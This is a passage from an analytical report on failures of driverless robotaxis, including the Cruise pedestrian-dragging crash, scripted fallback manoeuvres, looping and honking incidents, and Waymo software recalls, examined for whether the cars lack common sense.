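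A person who sees heavy smoke has reason to slow down even if she doesn't know what is burning. She can't see what is behind the smoke, and a fire producing that much of it probably has people and hoses around it. She can infer this without seeing a cone or flare. A car that detected heavy smoke but represented it only as poor visibility might slow down and still drive into the fire scene.

Zoox first used a temporary measure to keep its vehicles away from active fires, and had updated the software in all of them by 15 July. It had found no other event of this kind. The update improves how the vehicles detect and respond to heavy smoke, so a fire scene with hoses and crews but little smoke would be a better test of their wider understanding.

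### An order from someone out of sight

Robotaxis can respond to a person directing traffic. A crash report from November 2024, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, describes a Waymo in San Francisco that slowed to a stop for a traffic control officer. This is weak evidence because the light was turning red at the same moment and the car would have stopped anyway.

The Waymo in the 8 May 2026 crash that led to recall 26E087 evidently detected the officer's signal, since it stopped. But it failed to keep following the order once passing traffic hid him.

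The system may have stopped tracking the officer, as happened with the hidden cyclist in the earlier example. Or it may have tracked his position accurately, while the planner used only the gesture visible at that moment and so registered no instruction to wait.

Only the first of these is a failure to remember an object. Fixing it would not fix the second, because the software could keep track of the officer and still lose the order. It would have to store "wait" as a fact about the junction, along with the conditions that end it, such as a new signal from the officer. Traffic lights are easier because, unlike an officer who arrived ten minutes ago, they are marked on Waymo's map. The software therefore has a record of the light even when a lorry hides it.

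Engineers could add a timer that keeps the car obeying an officer's order to stop for, say, ten seconds after he disappears from view. A 20-metre lorry moving at 5 metres a second would hide him for about four seconds, so the timer would work. But if the lorry got stuck in the junction for a minute, the car would move off too early. A much longer timer would leave the car waiting after the officer had left.

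A human driver doesn't need a timer because she has a rough idea of why the officer stopped her. He probably did it to let other traffic through, so while that traffic blocks her view of him, she can infer that his order still applies. Once it has passed, she looks for him before moving. She might wrongly conclude that she can go, but an attentive driver is unlikely to forget within seconds that he told her to wait.

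This is perhaps the best case so far for missing common sense, narrowly defined, but it isn't conclusive. The software may have represented the order correctly and then lost it through a tracking error. Or the planner may still have had the order but given more weight to the junction looking clear.

AutoSpies reported that Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, and The Straits Times reported that it finished on 6 November. A good test would be whether the updated cars also keep waiting when a road worker with a stop sign walks behind a van.

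### A gap between patrol cars

In November 2026, a Waymo tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, Hogan explains, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on. Drivers have to infer from this, without a hand signal, that they should not pass. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before officers blocked it, Rivers reported.

The patrol cars signal that they are closing the road by how they move together. Each car alone is a slow vehicle with a space beside it, and passing a slow vehicle is usually sensible. If the software labelled every car correctly but did not infer the closure, a planner that penalises delay would favour driving through the gap.

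The move onto the shoulder fits this explanation. Cars normally stay off the shoulder, so something must have led the planner to use it. A robotaxi sometimes has to cross a line to get round a double-parked van, and the software may have treated the patrol cars as a similar obstruction. But it may also have failed to detect their flashing lights, or detected the closure and given it too little weight. No published account rules out either of these possibilities.

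The obvious repair, a rule against passing a police car with its lights on, would need an exception for police cars parked at the roadside, because the road would jam if drivers couldn't pass them. It would then need another exception for a parked police car that is blocking the only open lane. A driver can handle all three cases by working out what the officers are trying to do.

Hogan doubts this attempt would have ended very badly, because Waymos are good at avoiding collisions. The danger is that workers may be standing on a road they believe is empty. California's freeway ban followed five days later.

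The table lists each case with the explanation that fits it best. Most of these matches are tentative because no company has published the logs.

| Case | Best fit | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car stops on a hose, January 2023 | Hose not sensed or misclassified | Recognised without its consequences |
| Waymo creeps past a flare, February 2023 | Recognised without its consequences | Outweighed by another rule |
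| Cruise car ignores a reversing engine's guide, June 2023 | Recognised without its consequences | Movement of the guide or engine mispredicted |
| Waymo parks between an engine and a burning car, August 2023 | Recognised without its consequences | People outside the car |
| Waymos block roads in Austin and Dallas, 2026 | Undecided | Any of the five |
| Zoox enters heavy smoke, June 2026 | Smoke sensed but misclassified | Not sensed |
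| Waymo moves off after losing sight of an officer, May 2026 | Officer or order sensed, then lost | Outweighed by another rule |
| Waymo tries to pass a traffic break, November 2026 | Recognised without its consequences | Lights not detected; outweighed by another rule |

Half of the cases best fit the explanation that the software detected things correctly but did not represent what they meant. This is partly because the cases reached the public through firefighters, police and bystanders, who can describe what was in front of the car but not what its software had detected.

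### Has the rate fallen since 2023?

Nobody outside the companies can calculate whether these incidents have become rarer per mile. The 2023 count came from reports that firefighters chose to write, and a note on one report in April mentioned many more incidents that went unreported. San Francisco complained that the state did not require the companies to report or even track such incidents, so the city had to rely on chance reports from residents and its own employees.

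A later TechCrunch investigation found at least six incidents up to March 2026 in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo, according to TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. San Francisco's 55 reports also include near misses, blocked driveways and damaged hoses, so the lower figure is not evidence that the cars had improved. NHTSA's letter contains no count.

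The number of incidents per mile may well have fallen. If a fleet drives 20 times as far and has twice as many incidents, its rate per mile drops by 90%. Even then, firefighters in several new cities would be seeing the problem for the first time, and NHTSA could still truthfully describe a pattern.

Even a rate per mile would be a rough guide, because a car can drive thousands of miles without passing a fire. San Francisco's Engine 3 alone answers about 9,100 calls a year, so robotaxis there probably meet more emergency crews per mile than they would in a quiet suburb. A better measure would be the share of emergency scenes that the cars handle properly. A fleet that mishandles ten of 1,000 scenes would generate ten times as many complaints as a fleet that mishandles one of ten, even though its failure rate is 1% rather than 10%.

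## The Cruise pedestrian dragging and other fallback manoeuvres that misfire

San Francisco's firefighters complained mostly about robotaxis that stopped and did not move again. On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car in the city hit a woman and stopped, but then began a fallback manoeuvre while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Few robotaxi crashes have such a full public record. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, examined the car's logs. Cruise (2024) released a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis, along with a law firm's report on the company's conduct, and Koopman combined the two into one timeline. Cruise paid for both investigations and supplied the data, so findings that count against the company are more credible than those that excuse it.

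### The crash second by second

The table counts seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman. A minus sign means before the impact.

| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Lidar detects the woman, and the software labels her a pedestrian | Slowing for a red light |
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crossing on the far side of the junction | 5.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Having crossed the Cruise car's lane, she pauses in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way | About 15 mph |
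| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The software stops tracking her continuously | About 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
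| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath | Rising to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault and starts to stop the car | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The woman had crossed against a "Do Not Walk" signal, but the police judged the Nissan's driver most at fault. The Cruise car had tracked her well across one street and onto the next until the Nissan hit her.

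Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software's forecasts of their paths already pointed to a collision. Exponent found that the software checked both forecasts against the Cruise car's own path, but not against each other. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that it had no way to represent such a collision or its results. Most drivers who saw a car about to hit someone a few feet away would expect the impact to move that person, perhaps into their own path.

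As the woman tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof, the software labelled her correctly only some of the time. By the end it detected "occupied space" ahead of the car. The car braked only because its rules treated any such space as a possible pedestrian.

### Could the car have stopped in time?

A braking car needs a distance that grows with the square of its speed:

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

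When the woman landed in its lane, the Cruise car was doing 18.4 miles an hour, or 8.2 metres a second. If it could slow at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it would have needed 8.2² / (2 × 7), or about 4.8 metres, to stop. It had 21.5 feet, or 6.55 metres. The remaining 1.7 metres would have given the brakes about a fifth of a second to take hold. Exponent, which allowed for the delay in this car's brakes, calculated that the car would have avoided all contact only if the software had sent a braking command by the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact.

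The software sent the brake command half a second later, and the car slowed by only 0.5 miles an hour before it hit the pedestrian. The software had predicted a collision 0.41 seconds before impact. If the car had braked then, it would have hit her at about 15 miles an hour, under the same assumptions. Koopman sees the delay as part of the trade-off between reacting quickly and avoiding phantom braking.

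Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, assuming that drivers need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. By Exponent's own figures, a driver who reacted two seconds after the Nissan's impact would have braked 0.9 seconds before contact, early enough to stop in a car with similar brakes, while one who took two and a half seconds would have been too late. The conclusion therefore holds for most drivers, though perhaps not for the quickest.

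Koopman argues that the car should have slowed earlier, while the woman was still crossing its lane. The car was travelling at about 13.5 miles an hour when she left the lane. If it had stayed at that speed, it would have been further back when she landed and would have needed only 2.6 metres to stop.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic. Cruise said in its recall filing that the choice depended on who else was involved, which part of the car took the impact, and how severe the collision seemed.

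To find which part of the car had taken the impact, the software checked its record of where nearby objects had been just before. The woman was then so close to the car that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

The preset response was an emergency stop for a frontal impact with a pedestrian and a stop in the outermost lane for a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the car's position as a proper stopping place, so the car moved off to find one.

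Either mistake alone would probably have been harmless. The car would have stayed still if it had diagnosed the situation correctly, and it would already have been where it was meant to go if its map had been correct.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about how much it mattered that the software had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian. Exponent found that her missing label did not contribute to the restart, because after a collision the software treated everything other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. The car moved forward because of her recorded position. Koopman replies that the software had recent evidence that a car had struck a pedestrian, who had then vanished from its list of objects. He thinks that should have kept the car still until remote staff approved a move. Both can be right, because the label made no difference to the procedure Cruise had written, but a better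 procedure would have taken account of a missing person.

The car had also requested remote help. Staff connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already dragging her.

While the car moved, a camera on its left side recorded the pedestrian's feet and lower legs. The software detected the legs briefly but did not label or track them. Koopman suggests that its training data contained no pictures of legs sticking out from under the car. The pedestrian's body resisted the movement, and the traction control system intervened 3.8 seconds after the impact. By then the wheels had turned by different amounts. According to Luu, whose notes summarise the law firm's report, the car's systems wrongly attributed this to a failed wheel-speed sensor.

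That fault, which triggered the final stop, was a wrong diagnosis, like the one that had started the dragging. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it could have gone on for up to 100.

Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. But it conceded that an alert driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

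The woman survived with severe injuries.

### How rare was it?

At a meeting the next day, Vogt reportedly described the crash as an extremely rare event and an "edge case". Engineers had asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, but he and the chief operating officer kept it running, citing the cars' overall safety record. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", but he considers it quite foreseeable that a car will hit a pedestrian and throw her into another lane.

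Cruise then spent three weeks reviewing past drives and running simulations. It estimated that, with this software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take at least 800 years to cover that distance. Over the 270 million driverless miles that Waymo claims for its fleet, the same rate would produce between three and 27 such collisions.

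Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total when the crash happened. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision by then was between 5% and 40%. We can't tell from one crash whether the estimate was too low or Cruise was unlucky.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems (recall 23E-086) and said that the updated car would have stayed still. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) notes, however, that Cruise had ceased operating by the time NHTSA closed its investigation. Cruise had shown reporters a video that ended before the dragging and had left the dragging out of its first two reports to NHTSA, although the lawyers it hired did not find evidence that it set out to mislead regulators.

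### Why fallbacks follow scripts

Engineers prepare simple emergency actions in advance and link each one to a trigger, because the car can't always use its normal planning or wait for remote advice. The emergency may have damaged the sensors or computers needed for planning, and at 40 miles an hour the car travels about 90 metres in the five seconds that Cruise's remote staff took to connect.

Cruise graded faults from one to five, where one meant a minor fault that could wait for maintenance. The table lists the responses to the other four grades and to two kinds of collision with a pedestrian. The last column is an inference about the kind of situation each response suits.

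| Trigger | Scripted response | Situation it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable fault in a safety system (grade 2) | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return to base | The fault gets no worse |
| Fault that puts normal driving at risk (grade 3) | Pull over, park and turn on the hazard lights | There is a free, safe place at the roadside |
| Partial loss of self-driving (grade 4) | Slow gradually and steer clear of junctions and other high-risk areas | The road ahead leaves room to slow down |
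| Total loss of self-driving (grade 5) | Stop quickly in the lane | Drivers behind can stop or get past |
| Frontal impact with a pedestrian | Make an emergency stop | Staying put brings no new danger |
| Side impact with a pedestrian | Stop in the outermost lane | Nobody is under the car |

A scripted fallback manoeuvre is fast and dependable because it ignores most of the scene. The trigger reduces a situation to a few facts, such as "side impact, pedestrian", and engineers designed the response for a typical situation of that kind. If the facts are wrong or the situation isn't typical, the car carries out the response anyway.

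These scripts are usually meant to reach a minimal risk condition, a term from J3016, a document in which the engineering body SAE International defines the vocabulary of automated driving. Koopman quotes the definition as a "stable stopped" condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. J3016 excludes safety from its scope, and the definition mentions only crashes, so it does not cover a blocked ambulance or a trapped person. The Cruise car was stable and stopped when it came to rest with a rear tyre on the woman's legs.

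According to *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), the minimal risk condition assumes that a car that moves less is less likely to hit anything, and that its surroundings can adapt to a stationary or slow car. Other drivers can steer round it on a wide road at noon, but drivers in a narrow street, or a fire crew whose way it blocks, may not be able to.

Their evidence is a list of eleven incidents from news reports and official proceedings, five of them from a single hearing. This is enough to show that the problem exists, but not how often it occurs. They also describe a car that pinned a pedestrian under a tyre and did more harm by stopping suddenly. If they mean the Cruise crash, they draw the wrong lesson, because the sudden stop was correct and the car did the extra harm when it drove on.

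### When a whole group of cars stops

Two months before the dragging, about ten Cruise robotaxis stopped at the same time in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets. Tandon and colleagues say the cars clustered in the traffic lanes and could not clear the road. Their account gives no cause, but ten separate faults at once would be unlikely, so something the cars shared probably stopped them.

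A scripted stop in the lane is tolerable when one car does it, because traffic can usually get past. Ten cars stopping together in narrow streets block traffic through the neighbourhood. Testing the script on one car at a time would not have revealed this problem.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over promptly after a collision because of public criticism of robotaxis that blocked lanes. If so, a fix for one faulty fallback manoeuvre helped cause a more serious failure. But the recall covers collision detection software going back to October 2021, so the pull-over rule may be older than the complaints of 2023.

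A script for pulling over can also lead a car into the wrong place. One night in April 2024, a Waymo returning to its San Francisco depot came to a closed ramp onto Highway 101. The company said the car pulled over to a "safe location", out of the traffic lane and in a coned-off area, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*. Other vehicles, some with human drivers, followed it into the closure, and six Waymos ended up there.

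The place was free of traffic because somebody had closed it, and a script that searches for empty space away from moving cars may be prone to select closed areas. The only other way out was the freeway, which was outside the car's operational design domain, since Waymo's cars at the time used Bay Area freeways only with a human driver. A few people got out and moved cones and a construction sign to let traffic through before a roadside team sent by Waymo cleared the lanes, which it did within half an hour.

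Weather can cause the same problem. Tandon and colleagues list a 2024 storm in Austin during which several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

By contrast, most of the cars in the standstill of 4 July 2026 may not have been carrying out a fallback. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that after the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge, crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures left around a dozen Waymos stuck in the north of San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) puts the number at dozens. Some waited so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them.

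Maxwell reports that a line of robotaxis sat behind a disabled Waymo at one junction and did not drive round it. A queue of ordinary cars formed behind them and stretched into the Presidio, a large park. A resident watched the drivers slowly work out that the Waymos weren't moving and overtake them one by one.

Waiting behind a stopped car is normally right in a traffic jam, because the car will move when the traffic does. Here the car at the front was disabled and was not going to move, and every robotaxi behind it was waiting for the one ahead. The scene resembles the traffic light stuck on red that Brachman and Levesque imagined. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion", which explains why the cars were slow to leave the area but not why they stayed behind a disabled car. They may have had no safe gap to pull out into, though other drivers evidently found room to overtake them.

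### A bad script, or missing common sense?

The argument that driverless cars lack common sense is that any script fits only some situations, and people use common sense to recognise which situation they are in. A driver who has learned to clear the road after a minor collision won't do it if she has just felt her wheels go over something.

One could object that a misfire is the fault of whoever wrote the script, since people follow bad scripts too. Human drivers followed the Waymo onto the closed ramp, presumably because following the car in front usually works. A new employee who does something absurd because a bad manual says to may still have plenty of common sense.

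The dragging gives this reply some support. Of the five explanations for a strange error, "sensed but misclassified or lost" fits the restart best, though the people who made the map also contributed to the error. Cruise's software had the right rule, to make an emergency stop after hitting a pedestrian head-on, but it applied the wrong one because it had her position wrong. On the narrow definition of common sense, then, the restart does not show that any everyday knowledge was missing.

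On the broad definition, which includes using that knowledge at the right moment, the case looks different, because the car had several other signs of danger:

- It had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute and lost her a few feet away, just after another car hit her.
- It had braked for something in its path, hit it, and run over it.
- A camera had her legs in view.
- Something was holding the car back as it tried to move.

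A driver with half of these clues would suspect that someone was under the car. The software handled them separately, using the collision to select a manoeuvre and treating the uneven wheel speeds as a fault in the car. Nothing in the published analysis suggests that the software could combine the clues to find the one explanation that fitted them all, but much of the analysis is redacted, and the redacted parts could describe such a check.

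A simpler script would also have prevented the dragging. Koopman recommends that after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian, the car wait until remote staff confirm it can move. This rule requires no understanding of what happens to a person under a car, and the wait might have been short, since staff connected within five seconds. So the case does not prove that the car needed common sense to avoid dragging the pedestrian.

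But the cruder rule also assumes a typical situation, in which staff are free to answer and the car can safely stay where it is. If a cyclist bumps a car on a level crossing, the car should not wait there for permission to move. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, cars waiting for remote staff added to the gridlock. Engineers could write exceptions for such cases, but only for those they anticipate.

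People and robotaxis seem to differ more in how they recover from a misfiring script than in whether they follow one. Human drivers joined the queue on 4 July, but left when they noticed it wasn't moving. The evidence from the ramp is less clear. The people who moved the cones solved their problem, but a closure can have workers behind it, so moving them was not obviously good sense. The Waymos there were also at a disadvantage unrelated to judgement, because their operator had ruled out the freeway.

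Engineers could check whether a repair did more than improve a car's scripted response by testing the car in situations the script doesn't cover. Suppose a robotaxi has stopped at the kerb to let a passenger out, and a child crawls underneath to fetch a ball. A driver who saw the child disappear beside her car would not pull away until she knew where the child was. Cruise's recall changed only the collision detection software, so it would not address this case, where no collision has happened.

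## Traffic cones, honking car parks and endless loops

Most of the failures so far began with something unusual on the road, such as floodwater, a fire hose or an injured pedestrian. But robotaxis have also driven round and round ordinary car parks and honked at one another through the night. These failures are mostly harmless, but they suggest that the software may accurately list everything nearby and still not detect that the car's own behaviour is pointless.

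A human driver on her third lap of a car park knows that it is her third and that her way of looking for the exit isn't working. The ability to keep track of what one is doing and judge whether it is achieving anything is called self-monitoring.

### A cone on the bonnet

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel, which campaigns against the dominance of cars, put traffic cones on the bonnets of empty Cruise and Waymo cars. Each car stopped and did not move until somebody removed the cone. Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that the group was protesting ahead of a vote by the state's utilities commission on letting both companies expand. The group stopped about ten cars on its most successful night that week, according to Mission Local (2023). The commission approved the expansion by three votes to one.

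Neither company answered questions about why a cone disables a car, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. A Waymo spokesperson told Mission Local that the activists' understanding of the cars was "incorrect", but the published statement contained no other explanation.

A cone on the bonnet may stop a driverless car because of how its planner chooses a path. The cone is a solid object directly ahead at almost no distance, so every path forward may appear to lead into it. It may also block part of a sensor's view. A car with no acceptable path is supposed to stop and wait for help. KQED describes a car's side lights starting to flash orange once the cone was in place, which would fit this kind of fallback.

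Stopping is also a sensible design, because something unexpected touching the car might be a person, as it was three months later when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

The cone protest is weak evidence that driverless cars lack common sense. A human driver would understand that the cone on her bonnet doesn't mark a hazard, as it would if someone had placed it on the road to do so, and she would get out, put it on the pavement and drive on. Even if the software represented this, the car couldn't remove the cone, and if it drove off, the cone might fall in front of a cyclist. It would still have to wait for staff, who could arrive within about ten minutes.

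By contrast, a Waymo in San Francisco kept driving with a parking ticket stuck to its windscreen in November 2026, according to Maxwell's *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (2026). The car couldn't remove the ticket.

### Signs that mislead

The activists' cones really were on the bonnets, but someone could also try to give a car false information about the road. Researchers have known for years that small alterations to a sign can make an image-recognition network misread it. More recently, they have found that written words in a scene can influence driving systems built on models trained on both pictures and text. These results don't necessarily apply to a robotaxi, which may be able to check what its cameras detect against a map and other sensors.

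Ziwen Wan, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, studied open-source driving software and found that everyday objects on the road could make a car halt abruptly, swerve or stop in the middle of the road, even when nobody was trying to trick it. He told KQED that this was partly because engineers program the cars to be too cautious. His findings are not specific to Cruise or Waymo.

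People misread signs too, but they can often catch the mistake by considering what following the sign would involve. A driver who thinks she has seen a 70 mph sign outside a primary school will doubt the sign or her eyes before she speeds up. Software that checked whether its planned behaviour made sense would have similar protection against both pranks and its own perception errors.

### Honking in an empty car park

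In late July 2024, Waymos began honking at each other in a San Francisco car park where they waited and recharged between trips. The noise woke neighbours as late as 4 a.m. One neighbour, Randol White, had been glad to see the cars arrive, but found nobody in them to complain to. "You're just yelling into the void," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024).

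Waymo had recently programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close towards them. The company told Kothari, for *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other* (2024), that this worked well in the city but that it hadn't expected so much honking in its own car parks. The honk can alert a distracted driver on a street, but in a car park full of reversing Waymos it mostly disturbed the neighbours.

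By mid-August Waymo had changed the software, but the honking soon returned. techyes' *Waymo honking san francisco parking lot depot fix not working* reports that so many cars came back at once that they queued in the street, where the restrictions on cars in the car park apparently didn't apply. One car reversed towards those behind it. The next car honked and backed up, which made the car behind it do the same, so one reversing car could set off nine honks in a queue of ten.

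Honking at a reversing car and backing away from it are both reasonable for a single car. But in a queue, backing away also means reversing towards the next car, and the rule apparently didn't account for that. Human drivers would have quickly realised that the honking was making things worse.

Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, apologised on a livestream that a neighbour, Sophia Tung, had set up to film the car park. By then, Waymo had updated the software at least twice, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. Waymo said it would love a feature that identifies other Waymos, according to Pena's (2024) *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*. This suggests that its cars treated each other like any other traffic, so they could not tell that there was no driver to warn.

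### Eight laps in Scottsdale

On 9 December 2024, a Waymo picked up Mike Johns in Scottsdale, Arizona, to take him to the airport, but it began circling a car park. He counted eight laps. A support agent told him over the speakers that there might be a "routing issue". She said she couldn't control the car but was trying to get it to pull over (Lake, *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, 2025).

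Johns nearly missed his flight. Waymo put the delay at about five minutes and didn't charge him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025). The company said that the agent had helped start the manoeuvres that resolved the problem, and that a scheduled software update later dealt with the cause, which it has not disclosed.

That same week, a video appeared of another Waymo repeatedly circling a roundabout. The person who posted it joked about being late because of "37 laps", but Waymo said the car was empty, so the number may be part of the joke. Futurism reports that the company again released an update without explaining the cause. The two loops may have had the same cause, since they were so close together.

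### How a planner gets stuck in a loop

A planner makes a new choice many times a second. If it keeps no record of what it has already tried, it can repeat a failed attempt indefinitely, because that attempt still looks like the best option each time.

Suppose a one-way lane runs round a car park and takes 40 seconds a lap. The north and south exits are 20 seconds apart. The airport is 300 seconds from the north exit and 330 from the south exit. A parked van blocks the north exit, but the car can detect it only from close up, and the software drops it from its list of objects once the car has driven past. (All the numbers are invented.)

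| Where the car is | Time to the airport if it leaves here | Time if it drives on to the other exit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| South exit | 330 seconds | 20 + 300 = 320 seconds | Drive on |
| North exit | Blocked by the van | 20 + 330 = 350 seconds | Drive on |
| South exit again | 330 seconds | 20 + 300 = 320 seconds | Drive on |

Each time the car reaches the south exit, the software calculates that the airport is 320 seconds away. After eight laps, the car has driven for 320 seconds, long enough to have reached the airport.

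One fix is to make the software remember the van, so that the car would leave by the south exit the next time it got there. But this helps only if the software has correctly identified the obstacle.

A more general fix is to have the software record its failures. If it adds 4 seconds to its estimate for the north exit after each failed attempt, the estimate rises from 320 seconds to 324, 328 and then 332. After the third failure, the south exit has the lower estimate, so the car takes it. This works even if the software never identifies what was wrong with the north exit.

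A failure counter needs exceptions, because a car may circle a block for a good reason, such as when its passenger isn't ready. Engineers can handle this by counting laps only while the car is trying to leave.

Driverless cars can also get stuck waiting. In November 2026, 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. According to Herger's *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (2026), the van had apparently parked in the lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing.

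If that is right, the planner may have weighed the same options over and over. Suppose it assigns a penalty of 100 points for crossing the line and one point for each second of delay. If it looks only ten seconds ahead, it compares 100 points with 10 and waits. Ten seconds later it makes the same comparison. A human driver also prefers not to cross the line, but after two minutes she concludes from the length of the wait that the van isn't about to move.

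### Dead ends and standoffs

In spring 2026, empty Waymos began driving into Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta, turning round and driving out. A neighbour filmed 13 in ten minutes, according to Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back* (2026). Another resident's estimate of 50 between six and seven one morning is plausible, since the filmed rate equals 78 an hour. Someone put a child's toy road sign at the entrance to keep the cars out, and eight Waymos got stuck trying to turn round.

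Waymo told Fox News that it had worked with its fleet partner to address the "routing behavior" (*Waymo driverless cars overrun Atlanta neighborhood, circling cul-de-sacs*). It has not explained the cause. According to ClubAlfa's *Waymo self-driving cars repeatedly invade a quiet Atlanta neighborhood*, the street's location near the northern edge of Waymo's service area may have contributed.

The Atlanta case resembles the loop in Scottsdale, but each Atlanta car may have made only one pointless trip. If so, no car could have detected the problem from its own repeated failures, and the fault lay in whatever kept sending cars there. A taxi driver sent to an empty dead end might still have called the dispatcher, especially if she saw a dozen other taxis leaving it.

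Robotaxis can also block one another. In August 2026, Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* described a 21-second video of two Waymos blocking each other at a junction until one turned right. Alvarez's *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (2026) reported that a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between it and another Waymo.

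A standoff can be more likely when both cars run the same software. If both give way, wait three seconds and then edge forward, each will detect the other moving and stop again. Human drivers usually settle this with a wave. Engineers can break the deadlock by having each car choose at random between a short wait and a long one. The cars will choose differently half the time, so the chance that they are still stuck after five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

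### How much do these cases show?

The loop in Scottsdale is better evidence of a missing ability than many of the more dangerous errors, because most of the usual excuses don't apply. The Cruise car had under a second to react to the woman in its lane, while Johns's car had about five minutes. It presumably had an accurate record of its own position, which would have been enough to detect the laps. Even The Autopian, which considers the story overhyped and points out that Johns could have pressed a "pull over" button, describes a robotaxi that "doesn't realize it's doing something objectively stupid".

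Brachman and Levesque's imaginary car at the broken traffic light has the same problem. Under their broad definition, a driver lacks an important part of common sense if she has all the relevant knowledge but never asks whether her actions are working.

Detecting pointless behaviour in general would take more than a failure counter, which is a few lines of code. The counter in the example detects only repeated attempts to leave by one exit, so it wouldn't have stopped the honking or the procession in Atlanta. The software would need some representation of what each action is for, such as that a honk is meant to alert a driver.

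The failures also do little harm compared with a crash. Johns caught his flight, and Cruise told Taylor that the cones had little impact on its fleet. The failures can be worse for other people. One woman spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a traffic light before she called the police, according to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*.

Videos are a poor guide to how often any of this happens. A circling car is funny and easy to understand, but people have little reason to film a car that finds one exit blocked and takes another. Waymo was providing more than 150,000 trips a week when Johns took his. Old clips also resurface. IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces* retold the honking story in 2026 and warned readers not to mistake it for a new event. The videos could also miss some loops, because an empty car that circles at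 night may have no witnesses.

This selection matters less for judging what the software can do, because a single loop that lasts for minutes is enough to show that the car had no working check against that kind of repetition. Knowing whether the repair added one would be more informative, but Ars Technica's *I'm getting dizzy* reports that Waymo did not answer when asked whether its update fixed only the routing at that location or a more general problem.

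## Software recalls, recurring failures and the long tail

Waymo never had to explain why one of its cars circled a car park in Scottsdale, because nobody classed this as a safety defect. But a recall filing must describe the fault and the remedy, so outsiders can watch for the same fault after the repair. These filings are the best public test of the premise that case-by-case fixes do not remove strange errors.

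The table lists the eight software recalls that Waymo filed up to November 2026 and three by Cruise and Zoox that came up in earlier sections. It is not a full list for Cruise and Zoox.

| Filed | Number | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy | Known recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 23E-029 (Cruise) | Mispredicted an articulated bus | 300 | Software | None known; California suspended the permits seven months later |
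| Nov 2023 | 23E-086 (Cruise) | Pulled over after a collision instead of staying still | 950 | Software | None known; Cruise later closed |
| Feb 2024 | 24E-013 | Mispredicted a towed pickup | 444 | Software | Unclear; a car swerved behind a towed tree in May 2024 |
| June 2024 | 24E-049 | Hit a pole | 672 | Software and map | None known |
| May 2025 | 25E-034 | Hit chains and gates | 1,212 | Software | One low-speed contact with a barrier arm |
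| Dec 2025 | 25E084 | Drove on while a school bus was still stopped | 3,067 | Software | Yes |
| May 2026 | 26E026 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane | 3,791 | Weather limits and map changes so far | Yes, under the interim limits |
| June 2026 | 26E035 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software, closure information, remote help | Yes |
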